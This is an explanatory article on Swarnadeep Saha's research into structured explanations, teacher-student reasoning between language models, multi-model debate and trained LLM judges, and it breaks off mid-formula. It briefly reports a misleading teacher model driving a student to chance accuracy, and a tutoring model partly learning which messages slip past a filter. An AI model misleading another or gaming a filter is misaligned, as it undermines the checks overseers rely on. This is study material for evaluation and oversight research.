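# Swarnadeep Saha's research on explanations, teacher-student reasoning and LLM judges

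## Who is Swarnadeep Saha, and what did the early work on explanations build?

Swarnadeep Saha is a machine-learning researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, who studies how language models reason and how to evaluate their reasoning. After an engineering degree at Jadavpur University and a year as a developer at Adobe, Saha took a master's degree at IIT Delhi (2015 to 2017) under the computer scientist Mausam. The thesis was on open information extraction, which pulls "subject, relation, object" statements out of ordinary text without a predefined list of relations, and two papers with Mausam dealt with sentences that contain numbers and sentences that contain conjunctions. Saha then spent two years at IBM Research in Bangalore, working partly on software that grades short student answers. In 2019 Saha began a PhD under Mohit Bansal at the University of North Carolina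 at Chapel Hill, which included two internships at FAIR, and defended the thesis in April 2024. Saha joined FAIR that August and works with Jason Weston on the Alignment team.

A few terms recur throughout this research. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. A reward model produces scores that developers use as the reward when training another model. A verifiable reward is a training reward that comes from checking an output against a known right answer. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check unaided. Saha's early papers mostly predate these terms, but they addressed part of the oversight problem by studying how a model should present its reasons so that a reader can find a faulty step.

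### Why a graph rather than a paragraph

Saha's early work built structured explanations, which are graphs, proofs or programs whose parts a reader can check one by one. Saha, Yadav and colleagues (2021) made the fullest case for them in *ExplaGraphs*. A task designer can require, for instance, that all of a graph's nodes connect and that no line of reasons loops back on itself, and a computer can test these conditions exactly. A graph can also show two reasons supporting the same conclusion, which a plain list of facts cannot do without repetition.

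Free text is harder to check than a graph because its parts are not marked. A sentence may contain two claims and depend on an unstated third, so somebody has to decide what the parts are before checking any of them. The difference is one of degree, though, because later work found ways to split free text into claims, and even in a graph only the form can be checked mechanically. Deciding whether a link between two ideas makes sense still takes judgement.

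### Proofs from facts and rules

Saha's doctoral publications began in 2020 with two papers on inference from text. ConjNLI, written with Yixin Nie and Bansal, is about natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) for sentences that contain conjunctions. In the other paper, a model had to produce a proof as well as an answer.

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) built on a task that Peter Clark and colleagues had posed the same year. The model receives a set of facts and if-then rules in plain English, together with a statement, and must decide whether the statement is true. Clark's system, RuleTakers, was a version of the language model RoBERTa and returned only the answer. PRover also returns a directed graph whose nodes are the facts and rules that the proof needs. Its arrows run from a fact to the rule that uses it, or from one rule to the next.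 One extra node stands for negation as failure, the convention that a statement counts as false if it cannot be derived from the rules.

RoBERTa reads the whole input and produces a vector for every word, plus one vector that summarises everything. Three small classifiers work from these vectors:

- The answer module takes the summary vector and predicts true or false.
- The node module averages the word vectors of each fact or rule into a single vector t, and predicts whether that fact or rule belongs in the proof.
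- The edge module takes each ordered pair of nodes i and j, joins their vectors to the difference between them, [t_i, t_j, t_j − t_i], and predicts whether an arrow runs from i to j. The difference term encodes the direction.

Training minimises the sum of the three errors, L = L_answer + L_node + L_edge. It ignores arrows that no valid proof could contain: from a node to itself, from fact to fact, from rule to fact, and to or from any node outside the proof. At test time an integer linear program, which is an optimiser over yes-or-no choices, selects the arrows. Write φ for the predicted probability of an arrow, and let e be 1 if the proof includes the arrow and 0 if it does not. The program maximises

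Σ [φ·e + (1 − φ)·(1 − e)]

under the same prohibitions, and under the further condition that the proof forms one connected piece. To put connectedness into linear form, the method adds an imaginary source, which sends as many units of flow into one node as the proof has nodes. Each node can drain a single unit. All the flow gets out only if every node is reachable.

Suppose the facts are "The kettle is full" (F1) and "The kettle is plugged in" (F2), the rule is "If something is full and plugged in, it boils" (R1), and the statement is "The kettle boils". With the negation node, there are four candidate nodes and sixteen ordered pairs. If the node module keeps F1, F2 and R1, the prohibitions eliminate fourteen pairs and leave F1→R1 and F2→R1. Suppose the edge module gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. F1→R1 alone would score highest, at 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, where 0.6 is the probability that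 F2→R1 is absent. Both arrows together score 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. But choosing F1→R1 alone leaves F2 unconnected, so at most two of the three units of flow can drain. The program therefore has to include both arrows, which gives the correct proof.

The connectedness condition rarely mattered, since only 57 of some 20,000 test proofs were disconnected without it. Removing all the constraints had a larger effect, lowering the share of exactly correct proofs from 87.1% to 81.9%.

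Accuracy depended heavily on depth, which is roughly the number of rule applications that a proof chains together. The figures are now out of date, but they are interesting for how the two columns diverge.

| Depth of proof | Correct answers | Exactly correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 93.2% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 65.1% |

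A proof counted as correct only if every node and arrow matched a reference proof. At depth 5, PRover still got about six in seven arrows right on average.

### Does the proof produce the answer?

Nothing in PRover's design makes it use its proof to reach its answer. The answer module never reads the proof's nodes or arrows, and at depth 5 PRover gave a right answer with a wrong proof for about a third of all questions. The main limit on this whole line of work is that a valid structure does not prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

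Saha and colleagues looked for consistency between proofs and answers, and pointed out that the share of questions with a correct proof equalled the share with both proof and answer correct, at 87.1%. This is weak evidence, because a model that answers 99% of questions correctly will almost always have the right answer when its proof is correct, whether or not the two are related. In the same paper, RoBERTa with the answer module alone scored 99.2%, practically the same as the full system, which seems more telling.

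Training on proofs still helped PRover answer questions. When both systems were trained only on depth-0 questions, PRover beat RuleTakers by 15 points on a test that went up to depth 5. On hand-written rule sets that neither had seen in training, PRover answered 86.5% of questions correctly, compared with 80.1% for RuleTakers. Learning to produce proofs evidently improved the shared vectors used to predict answers, but that doesn't mean a particular proof was the reason for a particular answer. The paper mentions the alternative of a model that predicts its answer from the proof, but leaves it for future work.

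A statement may also have several valid proofs, as about 13% of the questions in the deepest dataset did. In one case, the statement was itself a listed fact and could also be proved in longer ways, and PRover returned the simple lookup. Extracting PRover's three top-scoring proofs for every question did not help, since only a third were correct. In *multiPRover*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) therefore trained models on whole sets of proofs. One version predicts up to three proofs in parallel. The stronger version generates them one at a time, conditioning each on those before it, and stops when it produces an empty graph. Because a set has no natural order, training pairs predicted proofs with reference proofs in the way that gives the lowest total error. Proof F1, a score that penalises both missed and spurious proofs, rose from PRover's 84.7 to 88.7. multiPRover gives readers more proofs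 to inspect, but its output does not show which of them, if any, the model used to reach its answer.

### Graphs for everyday arguments

PRover's input states all the rules, but everyday arguments leave much of their support unstated. The ExplaGraphs task requires a model to supply that missing support. The model receives a belief and an argument, predicts whether the argument supports or counters the belief, and generates a graph that explains the prediction. For example, in the graph for an argument against banning factory farming, factory farming causes food, millions desire food, and the edge "necessary; not desires; banned" connects the argument to the belief. The wording is stilted because every edge must use a relation from a fixed list. About 79% of the graphs in the dataset contain at least one concept that appears in neither the belief nor the argument.

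Saha and colleagues collected the graphs from crowdworkers in a cycle of creating, verifying and refining. The writing interface required each graph to be connected and acyclic, with three to eight edges and at least two concepts from the belief and two from the argument. Three verifiers then checked the meaning. They saw the belief and the graph, but not the argument, and either said which stance the graph implied or marked it as incorrect. Withholding the argument was sensible because a verifier who knew it could have filled the gaps in a poor graph without noticing. If the majority did not arrive at the intended stance, another worker edited the graph. The share of correct graphs rose from 67% to 81% and then to 90% over the rounds. The finished dataset has 3,166 examples.

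Models went through a similar sequence of tests. A graph counted as fully correct only if the model predicted the right stance, the graph obeyed the formal rules, and a classifier trained on the verifiers' decisions could infer the right stance from the graph. The best system of 2021 passed on 20.0% of the test examples, compared with 83.5% for human-written graphs. The gap was wider when people judged the graphs, at 12.5% compared with 80.3%. The human judgments deserve more weight because the classifier agreed with people on only 68% of the model-generated graphs.

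ExplaGraphs also tested whether systems did better predicting the stance before or after drawing the graph, which bears directly on the limit already seen in PRover. Systems that predicted the stance first got 87.2% of stances right, though their graphs could have played no part in the prediction. Systems that drew the graph first and used it to predict the stance reached 72.5% at best. With human-written graphs instead, accuracy rose to 91.0%. Good explanations therefore helped, but the ones models could generate at the time were poor enough to mislead the classifier that relied on them.

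Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2022), in *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*, kept the stance-first order and worked on the graphs themselves. They started from T5-large, a general text-generation model, which left 20% of its graphs disconnected and put cycles in 6%. Their remedy was to show the model bad graphs. Some they made mechanically, by deleting an edge so that the graph split, adding one so that it looped, removing a needed concept, or swapping one relation for another. Others were the flawed human drafts that ExplaGraphs workers had later refined. One training method penalises the model unless it gives the correct graph a clear margin of probability over a corrupted one. The other, contrastive learning, compares vectors that represent whole graphs and minimises

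−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, h_i)/τ) ]

where h is the correct graph, h⁺ a copy with some synonyms substituted, the sum runs over that copy and the corrupted graphs, sim measures similarity, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as the correct graph moves closer to its reworded copy and away from the corrupted ones.

The contrastive method raised formal correctness from 51.0% to 60.5%, and the margin method raised full correctness from 34.7% to 43.5%. Of the corrupted graphs, the human drafts improved semantic correctness the most, presumably because people make subtler mistakes than random edits do. Moving from the base version of T5 to the large one helped more than either method, raising full correctness from 19.0% to 34.7% before either was applied.

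### From producing explanations to scoring them

One way around the limit is to produce the output from the explanation itself. Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Summarization Programs*, trained a model to write a small program whose steps compress, paraphrase or fuse sentences from a document, then ran the program to obtain the summary. Each step is still an opaque neural network, and in a small human check about 20% of the fusion steps introduced something non-factual. The summaries also scored about five points lower than those of the best summarisers of the time on ROUGE-2, a measure of word-pair overlap with human-written summaries.

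*MURMUR* (2022) extended the modular approach to generating text from tables and graphs. A grammar determines which modules can come next, value functions rank the options, and a search builds the reasoning path step by step.

Meanwhile, language models had begun to write chains of thought, where the formal tests for graphs do not apply. In *ReCEval*, Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023) tried to do some of the same checking on free text. In one of their examples, a model explains what keeps the Moon in orbit. One step concludes that the Moon and the Earth are both planets, which is unsupported and does not help answer the question. The final answer, Earth's gravity, is still right, so grading the answer alone would miss the faulty step.

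ReCEval splits each sentence into claims and separates the premises from the conclusion. It then scores two properties. Correctness has a local part, the probability that the premises entail the conclusion, and a global part,

1 − max P(contradiction between the conclusion and any earlier statement),

with an off-the-shelf inference model estimating both probabilities. Informativeness is the gain in predictability that a step brings:

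log P(answer | steps so far, including this one) − log P(answer | earlier steps only).

A chain receives the score of its worst step on each measure, on the principle that one bad step spoils the argument. The "answer" in the second formula is the one the model gave, which may be wrong. A step that leads to a wrong answer can therefore still count as informative, so the correctness measure is needed to detect the error.

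Prasad and colleagues tested how well the scores correlated with known errors, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On chains with planted hallucinations, ReCEval reached 0.89, against 0.62 for the best earlier metric. On hallucinations in model-written maths solutions annotated by people, it reached only 0.28, against 0.25. Planted errors are apparently much easier to find than the ones models make unprompted. For overall quality on the same maths problems, ReCEval scored 0.36, against 0.28. Prasad and colleagues also concede that a chain may not reflect the model's internal reasoning, so ReCEval's scores have the same limit as PRover's proofs.

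ReCEval's scores, though imperfect, were useful for choosing between solutions. The researchers had FLAN-T5-XXL, a mid-sized model of the period, write twenty reasoning chains for each maths problem and kept the one ReCEval ranked best. This raised accuracy to 20.5%, from 17.3% for the model's single most likely solution. ReCEval used other models to choose between the attempts. Saha's later methods, EvalPlanner and J1, train a language model to make such choices by reasoning in words.

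## Do a stronger model's explanations help a weaker one?

PRover's proofs could be correct without influencing its answers. When one model writes an explanation for another, an experimenter can test the explanation's influence more directly by supplying or withholding it and seeing whether the second model's answer changes. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) ran this test in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, pairing a teacher model that wrote explanations with a student model, usually the weaker of the two, that received some of them.

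### The teaching experiment

Both models first saw four to eight worked examples with human-written explanations. When the student worked alone, it wrote its own chain of thought and then an answer. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's, and the student wrote only the answer. Because explaining takes resources, the teacher had an intervention budget, which set the share of questions it could explain. This budget ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

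The questions came from three datasets. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated facts, such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert. CommonsenseQA is multiple choice, and GSM8k consists of school maths problems. A full explanation of a maths problem ends with the answer, so on GSM8k the teacher gave only the first step of the explanation. The models were two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 (Large and the bigger XL) and three of Meta's LLaMA, with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters.

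On StrategyQA, Flan-T5-Large answered 58.5% of questions correctly alone and 63.0% when the larger Flan-T5-XL explained every one. LLaMA-7B rose from 61.1% to 69.4% with explanations from LLaMA-65B. The Flan-T5 pair gained about as much on CommonsenseQA (84.8% to 89.7%), but on GSM8k LLaMA-7B rose only from 9.6% to 12.3% with LLaMA-13B as its teacher. Human-written explanations took Flan-T5-Large to 82.0% on StrategyQA, so it could evidently use good explanations, and the quality of the teacher's explanations limited its gains. When Saha and colleagues reversed the pair and had Large explain every question to XL, the weaker model's explanations lowered XL's accuracy from 68.1% to 61.9%.

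### Choosing what to explain

Even a good teacher will sometimes talk a student out of a right answer, so explaining everything is rarely the best policy. Saha and colleagues had the teacher rank the questions by expected utility:

Û = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre

ĉ_post is the teacher's estimate of the probability the student would assign to the right answer after reading the teacher's explanation, and ĉ_pre is the same estimate when the student relies on its own explanation. To make these estimates, the teacher reads a few examples of the student's past answers with and without help, then answers the new question as the student would. The teacher explains the questions with the highest utility until the budget runs out.

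Take three invented questions with invented estimates:

| Question | ĉ_pre | ĉ_post | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a giraffe stand upright in a shipping container? | 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Is the Eiffel Tower older than the Wright brothers' first flight? | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| Did Mozart live to see a steam train? | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |

If the estimates are accurate and the student picks the answer it thinks is more likely, it gets two of the three questions right without help. Explaining only the giraffe question raises its score to three. Explaining all three leaves it at two, because the student then gets the Mozart question wrong. Simpler rankings work less well here, because a teacher that started with the lowest ĉ_pre would choose Mozart second, and one that started with the highest ĉ_post would first explain the Eiffel Tower question, which the student already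 gets right.

The StrategyQA results for Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large follow the same pattern. The columns are intervention budgets, and the figures are the student's accuracy in percent.

| How the teacher chose questions | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.5 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Expected utility, with the correct answers | 58.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
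| Expected utility, with the teacher's own answers | 58.5 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 63.0 |
| The student's true confidence, with the correct answers | 58.5 | 76.6 | 80.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

The peak of 71.3% is somewhat suspect because the teacher itself gets only 68.1% of these questions right. A student can in principle outperform its teacher if their knowledge differs, but the formula uses the right answer, which the teacher had in the main experiments. Having the right answer can make choosing between two explanations much more effective, even if both are poor. For example, two random guesses at a yes-or-no question include the right answer 75% of the time. The 81.5% in the bottom row is best read as a ceiling, because there the teacher has the right answer and also has access to the student's actual probabilities.

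Without the answer key, the teacher treated its own answers as correct, and most of the benefit disappeared. At a 20% budget, expected utility beat random choice by only two points. The key mattered much less with a more capable teacher, LLaMA-65B, which gets 77.6% right alone. At the same budget, it brought LLaMA-7B to 66.2% without the key and 66.5% with it, compared with 62.3% for random choice. A teacher seems to need to be right most of the time to choose well which questions to explain.

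In the paper's most striking result, the weaker model taught the stronger one. Choosing by expected utility, Flan-T5-Large raised Flan-T5-XL from 68.1% to 70.9% at a 20% budget. This suggests that a weaker model sometimes supplies a fact that the stronger one lacks. It does not show that weak-to-strong supervision works, where a weaker model or a person guides a stronger system on questions that the supervisor cannot reliably answer, because the teacher had the correct answers here too. With only its own answers, Flan-T5-Large would have been wrong about the target on roughly two questions in five, and on those it would have favoured explanations that pushed the student towards the wrong answer. Saha and colleagues tried selection without the correct answers only with stronger teachers.

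### Adapting the explanation, and what the student keeps

Saha and colleagues also tried to fit the explanations to the student. They prompted the teacher with human explanations that had turned this student's wrong answers into right ones. With these personalised explanations, the Flan-T5 student peaked at 72.63%, about a point above the earlier peak. The LLaMA pair gained 2.4 points at a 20% budget, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the researchers conclude that the effect may be small. The personalised explanations tended to be shorter. When the question was whether a computer can be programmed entirely in Boolean algebra, the ordinary teacher defined Boolean algebra and computer programs, while the personalised one wrote only that Boolean algebra is used in computer programming. The shorter explanation nearly gives the answer away, so some of the small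 gain may come from stronger hints.

A further experiment tested whether the student learns anything that lasts. LLaMA-65B explained two questions per round for five rounds, and LLaMA-7B kept the explained questions as worked examples while answering questions that had not been explained. Its accuracy rose from 55.7% to 61.6%. With examples that had answers but no explanations, it reached 59.0% at best, so the explanations account for perhaps half of the gain. When the student learned from its own explanations, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 53.9%.

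A student that follows a good teacher's explanations will also follow misleading ones. A misleading teacher lowered Flan-T5-Large's accuracy to 50.8% at a 60% budget, which is about chance on yes-or-no questions.

### Are the hard questions also hard to explain?

A teacher with a limited budget would like to spend it where the student struggles, but those may be the questions that the teacher explains worst. Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, had looked into this a year earlier. They used Winogrande, a set of sentences with a blank and two candidates to fill it. To measure hardness, they trained the model RoBERTa on the dataset and averaged the probability it gave to the correct option over E passes through the data:

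μ = (1/E) Σ p_e(correct option)

A low μ means that the model rarely got the item right at any stage of its training. Crowdworkers wrote explanations for the 500 easiest items, the 500 hardest and 100 in between. These explanations were general rules about X and Y that did not name the options. OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote rules for a test portion of the same items, with five similar examples in its prompt. Both the crowdworkers and GPT-3 had the correct option, so they could fail only in explaining it. Three annotators then compared each pair of explanations.

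GPT-3's rules were as grammatical as the human ones throughout. On easy items they also supported the correct option about as well, though the human rules applied more widely. On hard items the human explanations were clearly better in more than 46% of cases. In one hard item, Justin spent less on dog food than Eric because one of them had a puppy. The human rule was that a puppy eats less than a dog, so its owner spends less. GPT-3's rule, that anyone who keeps a Y at home spends less on Y, was fluent but useless. People also struggled with the hard items, writing an acceptably general rule for only about two thirds of them.

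Questions that are hard for RoBERTa may not be hard for GPT-3, and the annotators judged whether an explanation was convincing, not whether it would teach a student anything. Still, the study helps make sense of the later experiment, which suggests that a question can be hard for the student and yet a poor one to explain. When the teacher explained the questions on which it predicted the student would be least confident, the Flan-T5 student's accuracy peaked at 66.8%, compared with 71.3% when the teacher chose questions by expected utility.

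### Adaptive teaching on newer models

The models in these experiments are long outdated, but the idea of a teacher that models its student has continued. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sherpa*, use almost the same difference as expected utility, and measure it where the 2023 teacher had to guess. They test a student on a maths problem repeatedly with and without a tutoring conversation, and train the teacher by reinforcement learning on the difference:

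reward = success rate after tutoring − success rate before

The teacher was Qwen3-8B and the student Qwen3-1.7B, both open models from Alibaba. On problems that the teacher could solve, the student got 36% right unaided, 48.6% after tutoring by the untrained teacher and 69.0% after tutoring by the trained one. Most students were artificially assigned a preference, such as for comparisons of alternatives, and a filter blocked any message that did not suit it. Some of the improvement from training must therefore come from the teacher learning which messages the filter allows. This can hardly explain all of it, since students without a preference reached 76.2% with this teacher and 63.1% with one trained only on students like them.

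In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested teaching on agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks within a limited number of actions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short reusable instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One version of the teacher saw only tasks and failed attempts. The other also recorded the student's habits and its own hypotheses about the student's failures, and set test tasks to check them. The student completed 75.00% of tasks without teaching, 81.04% with the first teacher, and 86.46% with the second. The second teacher did better in all four runs, though its lead ranged from under one percentage point to ten.

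A smaller teacher-student pair in the same paper shows how the diagnosis helps. The student, Qwen3-8B, kept failing to restock an inventory. The teacher varied the size of the inventory, found that the student managed two items but failed at five, and inferred that the student was running out of actions. It then told the student to fetch all the stock levels in one query. The student's success rate on inventory tasks rose from 8.33% without teaching to 91.67%. The teacher without a model of the student recommended checking items one by one, and its student completed none of the tasks.

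The benefit disappeared when Liu and Wu gave the teacher a description that greatly overstated or understated the student's ability, and none of the teacher's 48 proposed instructions passed a trial on practice tasks. A very weak student, Qwen3-1.7B, stayed at 11.7% whatever the teacher did. Students that already completed nearly 90% of tasks gained little and did no better with the adaptive teacher.

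Asking a model to think about its student seems to help less. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, showed models a learner's route through a network of rewards and let them reveal one connection. Most models' choices were consistent with working out which connections the learner didn't know about. Yet prompts that guided the models through this inference did not reliably improve their later teaching, and sometimes made it worse. So older models may not be the only reason personalised prompts had a weak effect in 2023. In *Sherpa* and *Teaching the Harness*, the teacher gets feedback on whether its help worked. It doesn't need an answer key for the test questions, but it still needs tasks with checkable results during training.

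### Discussion without a teacher

A teaching experiment decides in advance which model is to instruct the other. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, did without this and had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 discuss questions as equals. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then reads what all of them wrote, together with a few human explanations that had corrected the other models' past mistakes, and answers again. The discussion ends when the models agree, or after three rounds. A weighted vote settles the team's answer:

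â = argmax_a Σ_i f(p_i) · 1(a_i = a)

The last factor is 1 if model i chose answer a and 0 otherwise, p_i is the model's confidence, and f rescales the confidences. If two models answer yes with rescaled weights of 0.3 each and the third answers no with a weight of 0.8, the team's answer is no.

ReConcile scored 79.0% on StrategyQA. The best debate among three copies of a single model scored 71.3%, below the 73.7% of Claude 2 alone. These figures come from samples of 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but Chen and colleagues found similar trends on the full StrategyQA set. Using different models mattered most. ReConcile scored 72.2% with three copies of ChatGPT, whereas removing the confidence estimates lowered the score by only 1.3 points. A vote on the models' first answers scored 74.3%, so the gain came mainly from the discussion.

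When GPT-4 joined the group, the team reached 87.7%, compared with 75.6% for GPT-4 alone. This is arguably better evidence than the teaching result that weaker models can help a stronger one, because no model had access to the test answers. But debate among copies of one model already reached 83.7%, so only about four points of the gain can be attributed to using different models.

Such discussions are expensive, with up to twelve model calls per question. Chen, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDi*, therefore distilled them into one small model, meaning that they trained it on the larger models' output. They recorded discussions between GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 as graphs. Each node is one model's reasoning in one round, with a label for whether its answer was right, and arrows run from every node in a round to every node in the next. Unlike the structured explanations of Saha's early work,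 these graphs are training material that no reader has to inspect. The student learns from three losses:

L = αL⁺ + βL⁻ + γL_I

L⁺ trains the student to reproduce the correct chains of thought. L⁻ adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻), where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a correct and an incorrect chain. The penalty is zero when s⁺ exceeds s⁻ by at least 1. For L_I, a small graph network combines each chain with its neighbours in the discussion and predicts whether the chain is correct. Chen and colleagues discard this network after training, and the student then answers alone.

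The average score of the student, Mistral-7B, over five benchmarks rose from 46.17% to 56.88%. Training it only on GPT-4's correct answers gave 52.27%. Part of the difference comes from more data, because three models over several rounds produce more correct chains than one model. When the student was already trained on every chain, right and wrong, adding the arrows raised its score from 55.47% to 56.88%. This comparison is the fairest measure of what the structure contributed. The student used up to nine times fewer tokens than ReConcile, but its average remained far below ReConcile's 79.16%.

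### Budgets for planning and thinking

Saha, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *System-1.x*, applied the budget question to planning. A controller splits a problem into easy parts, where a fast planner writes the steps directly, and hard parts, where a slow planner searches through alternatives. The user sets the balance between the two. In small mazes, the combined system produced valid plans 70.4% of the time while exploring 13.6 positions on average. The fast planner alone had a success rate of 48.7%. The slow planner alone reached only 37.2% at that budget because the limit cut its searches short. With 24.4 positions, it reached about 94%.

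Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), with Saha as a senior author, studied the same question in models that write long chains of thought. Their benchmark, *OptimalThinkingBench*, combines accuracy on easy questions, discounted for unnecessary thinking (A), with accuracy on hard ones (U), as 2AU/(A + U), so a model must do well on both to score well. Of 33 models from 2025 or earlier, the best was OpenAI's o3, at 71.1%. The Qwen3 models used about 1,500 thinking tokens on questions as simple as converting a metre to centimetres, and scored about 24% on average whether their thinking mode was on or off. A router that predicted each question's difficulty and switched the mode accordingly raised their score to 46.9%. Perfect routing would have given 61.2%, so wrong predictions lowered the score by about 14 points.

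## How is a model trained to reason before it judges?

A model can also spend extra thinking on judging answers. Unlike ReCEval's fixed formulas, an LLM judge can assess answers to almost any kind of question. A pairwise judge compares two answers, and a pointwise judge scores just one. Pairwise judges have position bias, meaning they tend to change their verdict when the two answers swap places. Working with FAIR, Saha has tried to make judges more accurate and less biased by having them reason first, initially through prompts and later through training.

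### Splitting an evaluation into criteria

During an internship at Meta, Saha worked with Levy and colleagues on *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (2023), which divides the judge's work among three prompts to the same model. In the branch step, the model receives only the user's question and writes criteria that suit it, such as relevance and clarity for a piece about a trip to Hawaii. In the solve step, it scores both answers on one criterion at a time. The merge step either adds up the scores or has the model weigh them. The program does all this with the answers in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts disagree.

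The researchers tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions for which people had compared pairs of answers. These are the results for LLaMA-2-70B-chat on the writing questions:

| How the judge reached its verdict | Agreement with people | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.43 | 51.7% |
| Wrote criteria, then applied them all at once | 0.43 | 43.0% |
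| Majority vote over repeated verdicts | 0.52 | 35.7% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 0.55 | 17.3% |

Writing criteria did not improve agreement unless the model also applied them separately. Repeated voting, which used a similar amount of compute, achieved most of the gain in agreement but reduced position bias much less. The largest gains came on science and engineering questions, where agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.72 and position bias fell from 59.3% to 10.3%. GPT-4, which was already a much better judge, barely changed. On the writing questions, its agreement rose from 0.59 to 0.62 and its position bias fell from 17.3% to 17.0%.

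### Judges that learn from synthetic data

Training a judge requires comparisons in which the better answer is already known, and collecting these from people is expensive. Two earlier FAIR projects reduced or removed that need. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) started with a small set of human-ranked examples, then had Llama 2 70B score its own answers and train on the best and worst of them. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained the judge itself without any human preference labels. They used preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with one labelled as better. To produce the worse answer, they asked a model to answer a slightly different question. Five rounds of training raised Llama-3-70B from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Its agreement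 with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

### EvalPlanner: plan, execute, decide

Branch-Solve-Merge fixed the form of the evaluation in advance, as a list of criteria with scores. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvalPlanner, in which the judge writes its own plan of what to check. It writes the plan from the question alone, and the plan may include criteria, tests or a reference answer. The judge then applies the plan to both answers and gives a verdict. A judge trained to write out its reasoning in this way is called a thinking judge.

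Nobody had written model evaluations for it to copy, so EvalPlanner learns from its own attempts. For each training pair, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times in each order of the answers. An attempt counts as good if its verdict matches the known label and bad if it does not. The model first imitates a sample of good attempts, and then learns from contrasts between good and bad ones by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO minimises

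L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the good attempt, y⁻ the bad one, π the probability that the current model gives to an attempt, and π₀ the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes in the ratios. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good attempt and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.626 with β at 0.1. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, only pairs.

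In the paper's formal definition, the two attempts in a pair share the same plan. The plan therefore adds the same amount to both terms of the loss and cancels out, so DPO directly trains only the execution. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that the method optimises plans too. Plans could still improve indirectly, because the same network generates both the plan and the execution.

EvalPlanner raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on RewardBench from 84.0% to 93.9%. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 maths prompts, most of the improvement over verdict-only training came from DPO, which contrasts good attempts with bad ones. Training the model to output only verdicts gave 86.2%, training it to imitate good reasoning gave 86.8%, and adding DPO gave 90.5%. In the same setting, free-form plans scored 86.8%, compared with 83.9% for plans restricted to a list of criteria.

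The gains were less consistent on other benchmarks. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. It measures position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right whichever response comes first. EvalPlanner's training raised this score from 50.3% to 50.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 48.6% to 56.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

### J1: turning every judgement into a checkable task

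*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICLR in 2026 with Saha as last author, keeps EvalPlanner's data and replaces DPO with reinforcement learning. The data starts from about 17,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The maths pairs are simple to make. A model solves each problem several times, and a solution with the right final answer is ranked above one with a wrong answer.

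Most WildChat prompts have no right answer to check, so their training pairs are made with the altered-question method from Self-Taught Evaluators. In one training example, a user says that a table is to the right of a bag and to the left of a box, and that the bag is to the right of the box. The user asks whether this is possible, and the better answer correctly says no. A model then rewrote the question so that the objects could stand in the order bag, box, table, and answered that this was possible. That answer fits the rewritten question but is a bad answer to the original, so the pair has a known label. A program can check the judge's verdict against that label and assign a verifiable reward.

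The basic reward is 1 for choosing the labelled answer and 0 otherwise. The stricter consistency reward is 1 only if the judge chooses correctly with the answers in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalising wrong verdicts and rewarding the correct output format, but neither helped.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the judge writes a group of attempts, each consisting of reasoning and a verdict. GRPO compares every attempt's reward r_i with the rest of its group:

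A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

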